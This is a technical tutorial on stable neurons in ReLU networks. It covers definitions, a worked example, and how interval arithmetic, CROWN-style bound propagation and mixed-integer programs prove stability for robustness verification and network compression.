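# Stable neurons in ReLU networks: finding them, counting linear regions with them, and using them in verification

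## What it means for a ReLU neuron to be stable

A ReLU network is a neural network whose neurons apply the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is stable if, on all the inputs of interest, it always passes its number on or always outputs zero. A stable neuron acts linearly on those inputs, so we can ignore its ReLU when proving something about the network, shrinking it, or counting the linear pieces of the function the network computes.

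### The terms

A feed-forward network passes numbers from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes the vector h of numbers from the previous layer, computes its *pre-activation* z = w·h + b, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Training sets the weights w and the bias b. The last layer usually outputs z without applying a ReLU.

A neuron is active, or on, when it outputs its pre-activation unchanged, and inactive, or off, when it outputs zero. An input's *activation pattern* is the list of which neurons are on and which are off, and the inputs that share a pattern form an *activation region*. Within a region, each ReLU is either the identity or the constant zero, so the network is a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant).

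The *input domain* is the set of inputs being considered. A neuron is *stably active* over a domain if its pre-activation is at least zero for every input in the domain, and *stably inactive* if its pre-activation is at most zero for every input. A neuron is *unstable* if its pre-activation is positive for some inputs in the domain and negative for others.

Programs that look for stable neurons compute a guaranteed lower bound l and a guaranteed upper bound u on each neuron's pre-activation. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is stably active, and if u ≤ 0, it is stably inactive. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is *undecided* until someone finds better bounds, because it may be unstable or the bounds may be too loose to show that it is stable.

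Many papers call a neuron "unstable" both when it is known to be unstable and when its status is unresolved. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the word for any neuron whose status is "not yet known". Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, measured how far a quick bounding method overcounts unstable neurons in networks that classify handwritten digits. In the third layer the overcount reached 128.5 per cent, so more than half of the neurons that the method could not prove stable were in fact stable. A published count of "unstable" neurons is often an upper limit, so it is worth checking whether it includes neurons whose status is unresolved.

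### Why a domain is necessary

A neuron in the first hidden layer receives the input x directly, so its pre-activation is w·x + b. If at least one weight is non-zero, the pre-activation at x = t·w is t|w|² + b, which takes every real value as t runs over the real numbers. The neuron is therefore on in one half of the input space and off in the other, whatever its bias, so it cannot be stable over the whole space. It can still be stable over the valid inputs if they all lie in one half, which is why Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, call the word "valid" essential to the definition.

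Deeper neurons differ slightly because their inputs come from earlier ReLUs and are never negative. A second-layer neuron with no negative weights and a bias of zero or more is on for every input. Such cases are exceptions, but many more neurons are stable over a limited domain, so a claim that a neuron is stable is incomplete unless it names the domain.

### A network small enough to check by hand

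Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, so that the domain is the unit square. The first hidden layer has four neurons:

- A = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1)
- B = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- C = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- D = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 2)

The second hidden layer has three:

- P = ReLU(A − 2B + D + 0.5)
- Q = ReLU(B + C − 1.2)
- R = ReLU(B + C − 0.5)

The output is y = P + Q − 2R. The table gives the true minimum and maximum of each pre-activation over the unit square and over a small box inside it.

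| Neuron | Range over the unit square | Status over the square | Range within 0.1 of (0.2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 3 | stably active | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| B | −1 to 1 | unstable | −0.5 to −0.1 |
| C | −1 to 1 | unstable | −0.5 to −0.1 |
| D | −3 to −1 | stably inactive | −2.5 to −2.1 |
| P | 0.5 to 3.5 | stably active | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| Q | −1.2 to −0.2 | stably inactive | −1.2 |
| R | −0.5 to 0.5 | unstable | −0.5 |

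For the first layer, it is enough to check the corners of the square. The second layer takes more work because A, B and C cannot vary independently. D is always zero and A is always on, so P's pre-activation is x1 + x2 + 1.5 − 2B. Where x1 ≤ x2, B is zero and the value ranges from 1.5 to 3.5, which it reaches at (1, 1). Where x1 > x2, it equals −x1 + 3x2 + 1.5, which is smallest at (1, 0), where it is 0.5. The maximum pre-activations of Q and R depend on how large B + C can get. If B and C are both on, their sum is 2x1 − 1, which is at most 1. If only one is on, the sum is also at most 1. Q's pre-activation is therefore at most −0.2, and R's reaches 0.5.

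P also shows how a method can fail to recognize a stable neuron. A method that lets A and B take their worst values at the same time gets a lower bound of 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, so it cannot prove that P is stable. No input in the square produces both values, because B is 1 only at (1, 0), where A is 2. Tighter methods track the dependency between A and B and recover the true range.

### The same neurons over three domains

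Over the whole plane, all seven neurons are unstable, and two inputs are enough to show it. At (0, 1.2), neurons A, C and P are on and the other four are off. At (4, −6), all seven are in the opposite state. Over the unit square, only B, C and R are unstable. Two inputs again show their instability, since all three are off at (0.2, 0.5) and on at (0.9, 0.6).

If we shrink the domain to the inputs within 0.1 of (0.2, 0.5) in each coordinate, no range in the last column of the table crosses zero, so all seven neurons are stable. B, C, D, Q and R are off, A and P are on, and the network computes y = x1 + x2 + 1.5 throughout this smaller domain.

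If the box grows again, every neuron stays stable up to a radius of 0.15. B and C become unstable beyond that, and R becomes unstable beyond 0.4. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, saw the same pattern in image classifiers, where the number of neurons they could not prove stable rose with the radius. In one network, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, that number jumped once the radius passed 0.102.

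A neuron that is stable over a domain is stable over every subset of it, so a list of stable neurons remains valid when the domain shrinks. When the domain expands, unstable neurons remain unstable, but the stable ones must be checked again.

### Choosing the domain in practice

When the goal is to replace a network with a smaller one that gives identical outputs, the natural domain is the set of all valid inputs. For the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, Serra and colleagues use all 784-pixel images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Nearly all of these images look like noise, but a neuron must be stable on them too, so stable neurons are rarer than they would be on digit images alone. Engineers who use networks as stand-ins for a chemical process work with a narrower domain, the ranges their model allows for operating conditions such as reactor temperature.

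In verification, we usually want to know whether a small change to a particular image can change the network's answer. The domain is then a box around that image, restricted to valid pixel values, so each image has its own list of stable neurons. Stable neurons become plentiful on these boxes. For one classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and boxes of radius 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues proved all but about 121 of the ReLUs stable for the average test image.

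They also tested computing the bounds for all valid images and imposing the box only afterwards. The mean time to solve the remaining optimisation problem rose from 0.08 seconds to 56.47 seconds per image. The network and the question were the same, but the bounds covered a much larger domain than the question required.

Some bounding methods implicitly shrink the domain by adding an assumption, for example that another neuron is off. A neuron that looks stable under the assumption may be unstable without it. In the worked network, R is off wherever B and C are both off, but that does not make R stable over the square. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, 2023) exclude methods with such constraints when they look for stable neurons, because the constraints may filter out valid inputs.

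### What running data through a network can show

Sometimes the domain is just a data set. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) labels a neuron "dead" on a sample if it is off for every input in the sample, and "always active" if it is on for every one. These labels are useful and easy to obtain, but they apply only to that sample. According to the paper, a large share of dead neurons may indicate an unrepresentative sample or a fault in training.

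Sampling can prove that a neuron is unstable by finding one input that turns it on and another that turns it off. If the domain has infinitely many inputs, no finite sample can prove that a neuron is stable, because the proof must cover every input in the domain.

Random sampling can make an unstable neuron look stable. If the bias of Q in the worked network were changed from −1.2 to −0.999, the altered neuron would be on in a thin strip beside the edge x1 = 1, because B + C equals 1 along that whole edge. The strip covers about one two-thousandth of the square, so a thousand random points all miss it with a probability of about 61 per cent. When they do, the altered neuron is off at every sampled point, just like the original Q, even though only the original is stable.

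Zhong and colleagues prove that deciding whether a neuron is stable over a domain is NP-hard, so every known method can take very long in the worst case. Sampling can still shorten the search by ruling out candidates first. Serra and colleagues run the training set through the network, discard every neuron that shows both states, and check only the rest with an exact solver. On MNIST classifiers, the sampling step alone made the search a median of 3.2 times faster.

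A neuron is *nearly stable* if it holds one state on almost all sampled inputs but has not been proved to hold it on the rest. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, call such neurons "almost stable" and define them by a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, the neuron must keep the same state on at least 99 per cent of the samples. Treating a stable neuron as linear loses no accuracy, but they note that doing so for an almost stable neuron is an approximation and may reduce accuracy.

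### When the pre-activation is exactly zero

When a neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero, its output is zero whether we call it on or off. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) calls it off and describes that choice as arbitrary. Authors have chosen differently, so their definitions of stability differ when a neuron's minimum or maximum pre-activation is exactly zero.

The definitions above use non-strict inequalities, so a neuron whose pre-activation touches zero without crossing it still counts as stable. Tjeng, Serra, Zhong and their colleagues use this form, as does *Clip-and-Verify* (2025). *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) requires strict inequalities for both stably active and stably inactive neurons. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) allows a stably inactive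 neuron to have a maximum pre-activation of zero, but requires a stably active neuron to have a minimum above zero.

In the box of radius 0.15 around (0.2, 0.5), the pre-activation of B runs from −0.6 to 0 and reaches 0 only at the corner (0.35, 0.35), so B is stably inactive under the non-strict and mixed rules but not stable under the strict one. The neuron ReLU(x1 + x2) equals x1 + x2 everywhere in the unit square, but it is stably active only under the non-strict rule because its pre-activation is 0 at the origin, and only there.

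For verification and compression, the non-strict rule is the right one because it counts every neuron whose ReLU you can safely remove. The choice matters more for counting regions. If "on" means strictly positive, the origin in the last example has its own activation pattern, so a single point counts as a region. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example of a small network that has seven regions under a definition of this kind and three, four or five under other common definitions.

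*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a neuron unstable at a particular input if that input lies on the border where the neuron switches between active and inactive. This differs from being unstable over a domain.

### Where the idea comes from, and what a list of stable neurons is good for

Stable neurons became a research subject between 2017 and 2019, first in work on verification. A common way to verify a network is to write it as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and these variables make the problem slow to solve. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) pointed out that a neuron's variable can be removed if bounds on its pre-activation already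 show whether it is on or off. Later that year, Tjeng and colleagues called neurons "stably active" if the bounds show they are always on, "stably inactive" if the bounds show they are always off, and "unstable" otherwise. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues began training networks to have more stable neurons.

Work on linear regions also came to use stable neurons. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) counted the regions of small trained networks with an MILP of the same type, and Serra and Ramalingam then simplified that MILP by removing the stable neurons.

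Knowing which neurons are stable on a domain leaves a verifier fewer cases to consider. It also lets an engineer delete the stably inactive neurons and fold the stably active ones into the next layer without changing the network's output on that domain. Stable neurons also lower the upper bound on the number of activation patterns the network can have there. In the worked network, over the unit square, D and Q drop out and A and P become plain sums, which leaves y = x1 + x2 + 1.5 − 2B − 2R, with R = ReLU(B + C − 0.5). Three of the seven ReLUs remain, so at most 8 of the 128 on/off combinations are possible.

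The short formula is exact on the square but not guaranteed to match the full network outside it. At (4, −6), for example, the full network gives −10.2 and the short formula gives −39.5.

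## Proving stability with bound propagation

Bound propagation computes the bounds l and u on each neuron's pre-activation, layer by layer. It takes less computation than any other way to prove that a neuron is stable.

A lower bound l ≥ 0 or an upper bound u ≤ 0 proves that a neuron is stable, but if l < 0 < u, the neuron may or may not be stable. A method with loose but valid bounds can therefore miss stable neurons, but it cannot label an unstable neuron as stable. If two methods both give valid bounds, we can combine them by keeping the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound.

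The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but most tools compute in floating point. Luna, the program LeCates and Wu (2026) present in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, computes bounds that are sound only up to rounding error, and they say the other leading tools have the same limitation. If a computed lower bound is barely above zero, it is safer to leave the neuron undecided.

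### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method tracks only a range for each neuron. Suppose a neuron computes w·h + b, and we know that each previous output h_j lies between l_j and u_j. The sum is smallest when every h_j with a positive weight is at its minimum and every h_j with a negative weight is at its maximum. If w⁺ holds the positive weights (with zeros elsewhere) and w⁻ the negative ones, the bounds are:

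- lower = w⁺·l + w⁻·u + b
- upper = w⁺·u + w⁻·l + b

The neuron's output then lies between max(lower, 0) and max(upper, 0), and these two numbers go into the formulas for the next layer.

The formulas are exact for the first layer over a box, such as the unit square, because the inputs vary independently. In the worked network, A ranges from 1 to 3 and D from −3 to −1, so A is stably active and D is stably inactive. B and C both range from −1 to 1.

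For the second layer, the outputs of A, B and C lie in [1, 3], [0, 1] and [0, 1], and D's output is 0. Treating these ranges as independent gives P's input, A − 2B + D + 0.5, a minimum of 1 − 2 + 0 + 0.5 = −0.5 and a maximum of 3.5. The same calculation gives −1.2 to 0.8 for Q and −0.5 to 1.5 for R. All three neurons stay undecided, although P is in fact stably active and Q stably inactive.

### Why the error grows with depth

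Interval arithmetic treats a layer's outputs as independent, even though they all depend on the same inputs. The upper bound for Q uses B = 1 and C = 1 together, but B reaches 1 only at the corner (1, 0) and C only at the corner (1, 1).

The width of a neuron's interval is the sum of |w_j|(u_j − l_j) over the previous outputs. Because the sum uses the absolute values of the weights, its terms never cancel. P's interval has width 1·2 + 2·1 = 4, but its true range has width 3. The next layer starts from these too-wide intervals and widens them further. In a network with ten hidden layers, Plate and colleagues saw interval bounds grow exponentially with depth. Their bounds from linear programs were about two orders of magnitude smaller in the last layer.

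Loose bounds in an early layer also make better methods less effective in later layers. In a test on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, the third layer's bounds were much tighter when a more accurate method had computed the second layer's bounds (*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, 2025).

### Cancelling terms through stably active neurons

Xiao and colleagues improved interval arithmetic by using the stable neurons it has already found. A stably active neuron outputs its pre-activation, so we can replace its output with the weighted sum it computes and collect terms before taking intervals.

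In one example, an input x between 0 and 1 feeds two neurons with pre-activations x + 2 and −x + 2, and the next neuron adds their outputs. Plain intervals give a range of 3 to 5 for the sum. Both neurons are stably active, so the sum is always (x + 2) + (−x + 2) = 4, which the improved method finds exactly. The improved method needs more memory and time, because bounding a network with d layers takes on the order of d² additional matrix multiplications.

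They tested both versions on digit classifiers with three ReLU layers, counting the neurons that each method left undecided in boxes around test images. In the first layer the counts matched the reference exactly. In the second, even plain intervals overcounted by less than 2 per cent. The third layer, which has 100 neurons, was much worse:

| Network | Unstable (reference) | Improved intervals | Plain intervals |
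|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.1, control | 31.7 | 43.4 (+36.8%) | 70.0 (+120.5%) |
| Radius 0.1, trained for stability | 14.7 | 19.0 (+29.4%) | 33.5 (+128.5%) |
| Radius 0.2, control | 37.9 | 48.9 (+28.9%) | 69.8 (+84.0%) |
| Radius 0.2, trained for stability | 24.1 | 28.4 (+18.1%) | 40.5 (+68.3%) |
| Radius 0.3, control | 40.7 | 46.0 (+12.9%) | 48.3 (+18.5%) |
| Radius 0.3, trained for stability | 28.6 | 31.2 (+8.9%) | 32.1 (+12.2%) |

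In their main text, Xiao and colleagues compare 128.5 per cent for plain intervals with 36.8 per cent for improved ones, but the two figures come from different networks. Plain and improved intervals give 120.5 and 36.8 per cent on one network, and 128.5 and 29.4 per cent on the other.

These percentages also overstate the problem for the whole network, because most of the unstable neurons are in the second layer. Across all three layers of the first control network, plain intervals left about 320 neurons undecided against a reference count of 278, an overcount of 15 per cent. The reference verifier tightened its bounds with linear programs by default, so its counts may be slightly too high.

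The improved method gives the same lower bound for P's pre-activation, −0.5. Substituting A = x1 + x2 + 1 turns the pre-activation into x1 + x2 + 1.5 − 2B, but B is undecided, so the method still replaces B with the interval from 0 to 1. To get a tighter bound, we have to keep some of B's dependence on the inputs.

### Replacing an undecided ReLU by two lines

A linear relaxation encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. If the pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then:

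- ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
- ReLU(z) ≥ αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1

The upper line is the chord joining the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph of the ReLU. The lower line passes through the origin, and we may choose its slope. Slope 0 gives ReLU(z) ≥ 0, and slope 1 gives ReLU(z) ≥ z, which, according to *TorchLean* (2026), is the tightest choice when z is likely to be positive. A common rule picks slope 1 if u > −l and slope 0 otherwise, to minimize the area between the lines.

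The chord lies furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u + |l|). The width of the interval is therefore not a reliable measure of how loose the relaxation is. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives an example in which one neuron ranges from −2 to 18 and another from −4 to 4. The first interval is much wider, but its largest gap is 1.8, compared with 2.0 for the second. If an undecided neuron's interval only just crosses zero, the gap is very small.

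The relaxation is exact for stable neurons, because a stably active neuron outputs its pre-activation and a stably inactive one outputs zero. Only undecided neurons add error, and *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this loss of precision as compounding from layer to layer.

### Substituting backwards to the inputs

CROWN and DeepPoly are two names for what LeCates and Wu treat as the same method. It uses these lines to express a bound on any neuron directly in terms of the network's inputs. To find a lower bound, it proceeds as follows:

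1. Write the neuron's pre-activation as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
2. Replace each stably active output by its pre-activation and each stably inactive output by zero.
3. Replace each undecided output by its lower line if its coefficient is positive, and by its chord if the coefficient is negative.
4. Collect terms, and repeat with the layer before until only the inputs remain.
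5. Take the minimum over the domain.

An upper bound works the same way with the two lines swapped. If the domain is a box, the last step for the lower bound is to take the linear function's value at the centre and subtract the sum of each coefficient's absolute value times the radius in that coordinate.

For P we need a lower bound on A − 2B + D + 0.5. A is exactly x1 + x2 + 1, and D is 0. The coefficient of B is negative, so we use its chord, which for l = −1 and u = 1 is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. This gives

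P's pre-activation ≥ (x1 + x2 + 1) − (x1 − x2 + 1) + 0.5 = 2·x2 + 0.5.

The smallest value of 2·x2 + 0.5 over the square is 0.5, so P is stably active. The bound even equals the true minimum.

The proof depends on knowing that A is stable. If we had used only A ≥ 1, the bound would have been 1 − (x1 − x2 + 1) + 0.5 = 0.5 − x1 + x2, whose minimum is −0.5. Substituting the exact expression for A brings in an x1 that cancels the −x1 from B. Each neuron we prove stable can tighten the bounds on later neurons in the same way.

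For Q and R we need an upper bound on B + C. Both coefficients are positive, so both neurons get their chords, (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 for B and (x1 + x2)/2 for C. These add up to x1 + 0.5. Q's pre-activation is then at most x1 − 0.7, and so at most 0.3, while R's is at most x1, and so at most 1. With slope 0 for the lower lines, the full results are:

| Neuron | True range | Intervals | Backward substitution |
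|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 to 3.5, undecided | 0.5 to 3.5, proved active |
| Q | −1.2 to −0.2 | −1.2 to 0.8, undecided | −1.2 to 0.3, undecided |
| R | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5, undecided | −0.5 to 1, undecided |

No valid bounds could settle R, which really is unstable. Q is stably inactive, so the method has missed it.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, says one backward pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation. But the relaxation needs bounds on each hidden layer before it can bound the next, so the method runs a separate pass for each hidden layer. Each pass also needs a row of coefficients for every neuron being bounded.

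To save computation, Luna runs interval arithmetic first and applies backward substitution only to the neurons that it doesn't prove stable. The other neurons don't need tighter bounds, because the relaxation of a stable neuron is exact however loose its bounds are. Luna also has a mode that needs less computation, CROWN-IBP, which uses interval bounds for all the hidden layers and runs a single backward pass from the output.

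### Optimising the slopes

Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, but some slopes give much better bounds. With slope 1 for B, the upper bound for P would be 4.5, worse than the 3.5 from plain intervals.

Sometimes both slope 0 and slope 1 fail where a slope in between succeeds. Suppose we add a neuron S = ReLU(C − 0.5A + 1.2) to the second layer of the worked network. Its true range over the square is 0.2 to 0.7, so it is stably active. Writing s for x1 + x2, which runs from 0 to 2, backward substitution gives the lower bound

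α(s − 1) − 0.5s + 0.7,

where α is the slope of C's lower line. With α = 0, the minimum is −0.3, at s = 2. With α = 1, it is −0.3 again, this time at s = 0. With α = 0.5, s cancels and the bound is 0.2 everywhere, which is the true minimum. Any slope from 0.3 to 0.7 proves that S is active.

α-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient steps. It starts from CROWN's slopes, computes the bound, moves each slope in the direction that improves the bound, and resets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1. It then runs the whole backward pass again. Every intermediate set of slopes gives a valid bound, so we can stop at any time and keep the best result. LeCates and Wu note that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two verifiers in the last two editions of the annual VNN-COMP competition, are based on α-CROWN.

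The best slope depends on which neuron we are bounding. A slope of 0.5 for C proves that S is active, but a slope of 0 gives the best lower bound for R. Luna therefore keeps a separate set of slopes for each backward pass, with different slopes for lower and upper bounds.

Verifiers usually optimise the slopes for the network's output, which matters if the aim is to list the stable neurons. In Luna, the objective has no term for tightening the bounds on hidden neurons, so these bounds improve only as far as they help the output bound. The optimiser could even loosen a hidden neuron's bounds and make a stable neuron undecided again, so Luna always keeps the best bounds found so far. To classify hidden neurons, it makes more sense to optimise the bounds of the undecided neurons directly.

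### What better slopes cannot fix

Optimising the slopes does not improve Q's upper bound, because that bound uses only the chords of B and C, which have no free slope. As Li and colleagues point out, a chord depends only on l and u, so it moves only if those bounds become tighter. In a deeper network, better slopes in the early layers can tighten them. Here the bounds on B and C are already exact, so Q's upper bound stays at 0.3.

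The remaining error comes from treating B and C separately. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that α-CROWN's linear bounds are as tight as possible for a layer whose pre-activations can take any values in a box. Any looseness comes from enclosing the true set of pre-activations in that box.

In the worked network, the pre-activations of B and C over the unit square fill a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The box around it has twice the area and includes the point (1, 1), which no input produces but which a chord has to allow for. On the diamond, B + C is at most 1, which would put Q's pre-activation at no more than −0.2 and prove that Q is inactive.

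An inequality such as B + C ≤ 1 is called a multi-neuron relaxation because it limits several outputs jointly. Such relaxations are tighter than single-neuron ones but much slower to compute. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing them only for a small set of neurons, selected with the rules verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into cases.

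The box is a looser approximation when the domain is a ball, meaning all inputs within a fixed straight-line distance of an image. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues keep a more accurate description of each layer's pre-activations, which raised the share of images they could verify on five image classifiers by 17 to 57.5 per cent over the best earlier methods. The ordinary method is still the standard choice for box domains.

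### How many stable neurons each method finds

Zhong and colleagues ran CROWN and α-CROWN on the same 12 image classifiers, with about 30 small boxes around images for each network. They then removed the stable neurons and counted the ReLUs that were left. Here are seven of the networks, with average counts and the average time for the reduction:

| Network | ReLUs | Left after CROWN | Time | Left after α-CROWN | Time |
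|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 1,536 | 992 | 0.14 s | 901 | 3.10 s |
| MNIST, ConvMed | 5,704 | 2,211 | 0.21 s | 2,189 | 2.05 s |
| CIFAR-10, WideKW | 6,244 | 567 | 0.28 s | 563 | 2.08 s |
| CIFAR-10, Resnet4b | 14,436 | 7,607 | 0.64 s | 7,449 | 10.97 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 48,064 | 3,251 | 0.32 s | 3,230 | 5.03 s |
| CIFAR-100, Med | 55,460 | 2,395 | 1.25 s | 2,352 | 12.09 s |
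| CIFAR-100, Large | 286,820 | 7,207 | 3.50 s | out of memory | n/a |

The remaining ReLUs include some that are always active, because Zhong and colleagues replace the stably active neurons they remove with a smaller number of new, always-active ones. The number of neurons that a method proved stable is therefore at least the original count minus the number left. CROWN proved at least 35 per cent of the neurons stable in the small fully connected network, and at least 97 per cent in the largest one.

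Optimising the slopes removed few additional neurons. On the small fully connected network, it removed another 9 per cent of the neurons that CROWN had left. On the other ten networks that fitted in memory, it removed another 0.6 to 3.2 per cent, and the reduction took 6 to 18 times as long as with CROWN. Zhong and colleagues chose CROWN for the rest of their experiments.

The five largest of the 12 networks in the table were all trained to resist small changes in the input, and the seven smaller ones were not, so the table does not show that large networks have more stable neurons. CROWN may do much worse on a large network without such training. Resnet4b, which had none, kept more than half of its neurons.

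For larger domains, Plate and colleagues compared plain intervals with linear programs on 1,080 small networks, each over the full input range of the function it approximates. The linear programs roughly halved the width of the bounds and raised the share of neurons proved stable by 5.5 percentage points on average.

Tighter bounds do not always prove more neurons stable. Plate and colleagues also rescaled their networks by multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, which leaves the network's function unchanged. This cut the average width of the interval bounds by 61 per cent but did not prove any more neurons stable, because multiplying both bounds by a positive number cannot change their signs. Comparing methods only by the width of their bounds may therefore reveal little about how many neurons they prove stable.

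The most recent comparison, by LeCates and Wu, also measured the width of output bounds and the run time, but not the number of stable neurons. They ran α-CROWN in Luna and in auto_LiRPA, the most widely used implementation, on 11 sets of problems from VNN-COMP 2025. On a GPU, Luna was roughly two to three times as fast on most of the sets. On one set, Luna's bounds were 10 per cent narrower, although both programs ran α-CROWN for the same number of steps. The number of undecided neurons can therefore depend on the software as well as the method.

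### Which method to use

Interval arithmetic is worth running first on a network of any size. It takes little more compute than evaluating the network a few times, its first-layer bounds are exact when the input region is a box, and every neuron it proves stable saves work later. It may be nearly enough for shallow networks, since most of the overcount of unstable neurons that Xiao and colleagues measured was in the third layer.

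For networks with between about a thousand and 300,000 ReLUs, CROWN on a GPU is the sensible default. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, it took at most a few seconds per box, even on their largest network. α-CROWN makes sense when the network is small or fully connected and each undecided neuron adds a lot of computation later, for example because a solver will have to consider both of its states. In the same tests, α-CROWN ran on networks with up to about 72,000 ReLUs and failed at 286,820, though a GPU with more memory would raise that limit.

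Bound propagation does not need a GPU on very small networks. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters and advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, Luna's α-CROWN averaged 1.4 seconds per problem on a 40-core CPU and 3.9 seconds on a GPU. On convolutional networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the GPU finished all 200 problems, averaging 13 seconds each, whereas the CPU failed to finish 30 of them within five minutes.

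For networks with hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons, the realistic options are CROWN if it fits in memory, and CROWN-IBP or plain interval propagation if it doesn't. Chiu and colleagues report that bound propagation scales to millions of neurons. Semidefinite programming, a more accurate optimisation method, needs too much computation to be practical above about 10,000 neurons.

When a larger domain contains many small boxes, it helps to store the linear functions as well as the numerical bounds. The bound 2·x2 + 0.5 for P holds on the whole unit square, so it gives a lower bound of 1.3 on the box of radius 0.1 around (0.2, 0.5). Recomputing the bounds on that box would give the true minimum of 2.0 but take more computation. *Clip-and-Verify* describes a network with three hidden layers for which recomputing all the bounds can take 10 seconds per box, while evaluating the stored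 functions takes 0.3 seconds. For this reason, many verifiers do not recompute the hidden-layer bounds during their search.

The size of the domain matters as much as the size of the network. All the counts from Zhong and colleagues are for small boxes around single images. The lines that enclose an undecided ReLU fit less well as the box grows, so CROWN will leave many more neurons undecided over the set of all valid images than in their table. Some of those neurons will be stable, like Q, but only an exact method or a relaxation that treats several neurons together can prove it.

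## Settling the remaining neurons with exact methods

Bound propagation left Q undecided even though Q is off everywhere on the unit square. Given enough time, an exact method settles Q and any other neuron. The time depends mostly on how many undecided neurons feed into the one we want to classify, because the method may have to consider each of them both on and off.

### Why deciding stability is hard

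Zhong and colleagues prove that testing a neuron for stability is NP-hard by using an earlier result that it is NP-complete to check whether a ReLU network's output is at least zero over a set of inputs. They add one more ReLU after the output, so the old output becomes the new neuron's pre-activation. A fast test for stability would then also be a fast test for the output. If the new neuron is stable, a single input with a non-zero pre-activation shows whether it is always on or always off.

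Only proving stability is difficult, since two inputs are enough to show that a neuron is unstable. The fastest exact method described below relies on this asymmetry.

### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

Most exact methods write the network as an MILP. Let z be a neuron's pre-activation, v its output, and a a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Given valid bounds l < 0 < u on z, Tjeng and colleagues use four constraints:

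- v ≥ 0
- v ≥ z
- v ≤ u·a
- v ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes v ≤ z. Together with v ≥ z, this gives v = z, and v ≥ 0 then means z cannot be negative. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes v ≤ 0, so v is 0 and z cannot be positive. The last constraint then has no effect, because z is never below l. The constraints therefore allow exactly the pairs of z and v that a ReLU can produce.

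For a stable neuron we write v = z or v = 0. Adding the weighted sums between layers and the limits of the input domain gives an exact description of the network.

The numbers l and u in these constraints are often called big-M coefficients. Any valid bounds give a correct encoding, but loose ones make it much slower to solve. Several early verifiers used −M for l and M for u. When Tjeng and colleagues tried this on their classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds.

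### Two problems per neuron, and when to stop

To classify a neuron, we separately maximise and minimise its pre-activation over this description of the earlier layers. The neuron is stable if the maximum is at most zero or the minimum is at least zero.

We only need the sign of each optimum, so the solver can often stop long before it finds the exact value. While maximising, it tracks the best value found at an actual input and a proven upper bound on the maximum, called the dual bound. If the dual bound falls to zero or below, the neuron is stably inactive. If the best value rises above zero, the neuron is active on some input, and only the minimisation problem remains. R is active on one of the two inputs in the first section and inactive on the other, so neither problem needs solving.

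A solver that runs out of time still provides a valid upper bound. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) uses this bound when the solver does not finish.

The exact optimum matters more if the bounds will serve as the coefficients l and u in a later MILP, but only for unstable neurons, since stable neurons are encoded without these coefficients.

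### Linear programs first

Letting each 0/1 variable in a neuron's MILP take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into a linear program (LP). Solvers handle LPs far faster, so the LP is worth trying first. It allows every combination of values that the MILP allows and some that the network cannot produce, so its maximum is never below the MILP's maximum and its minimum is never above the MILP's minimum.

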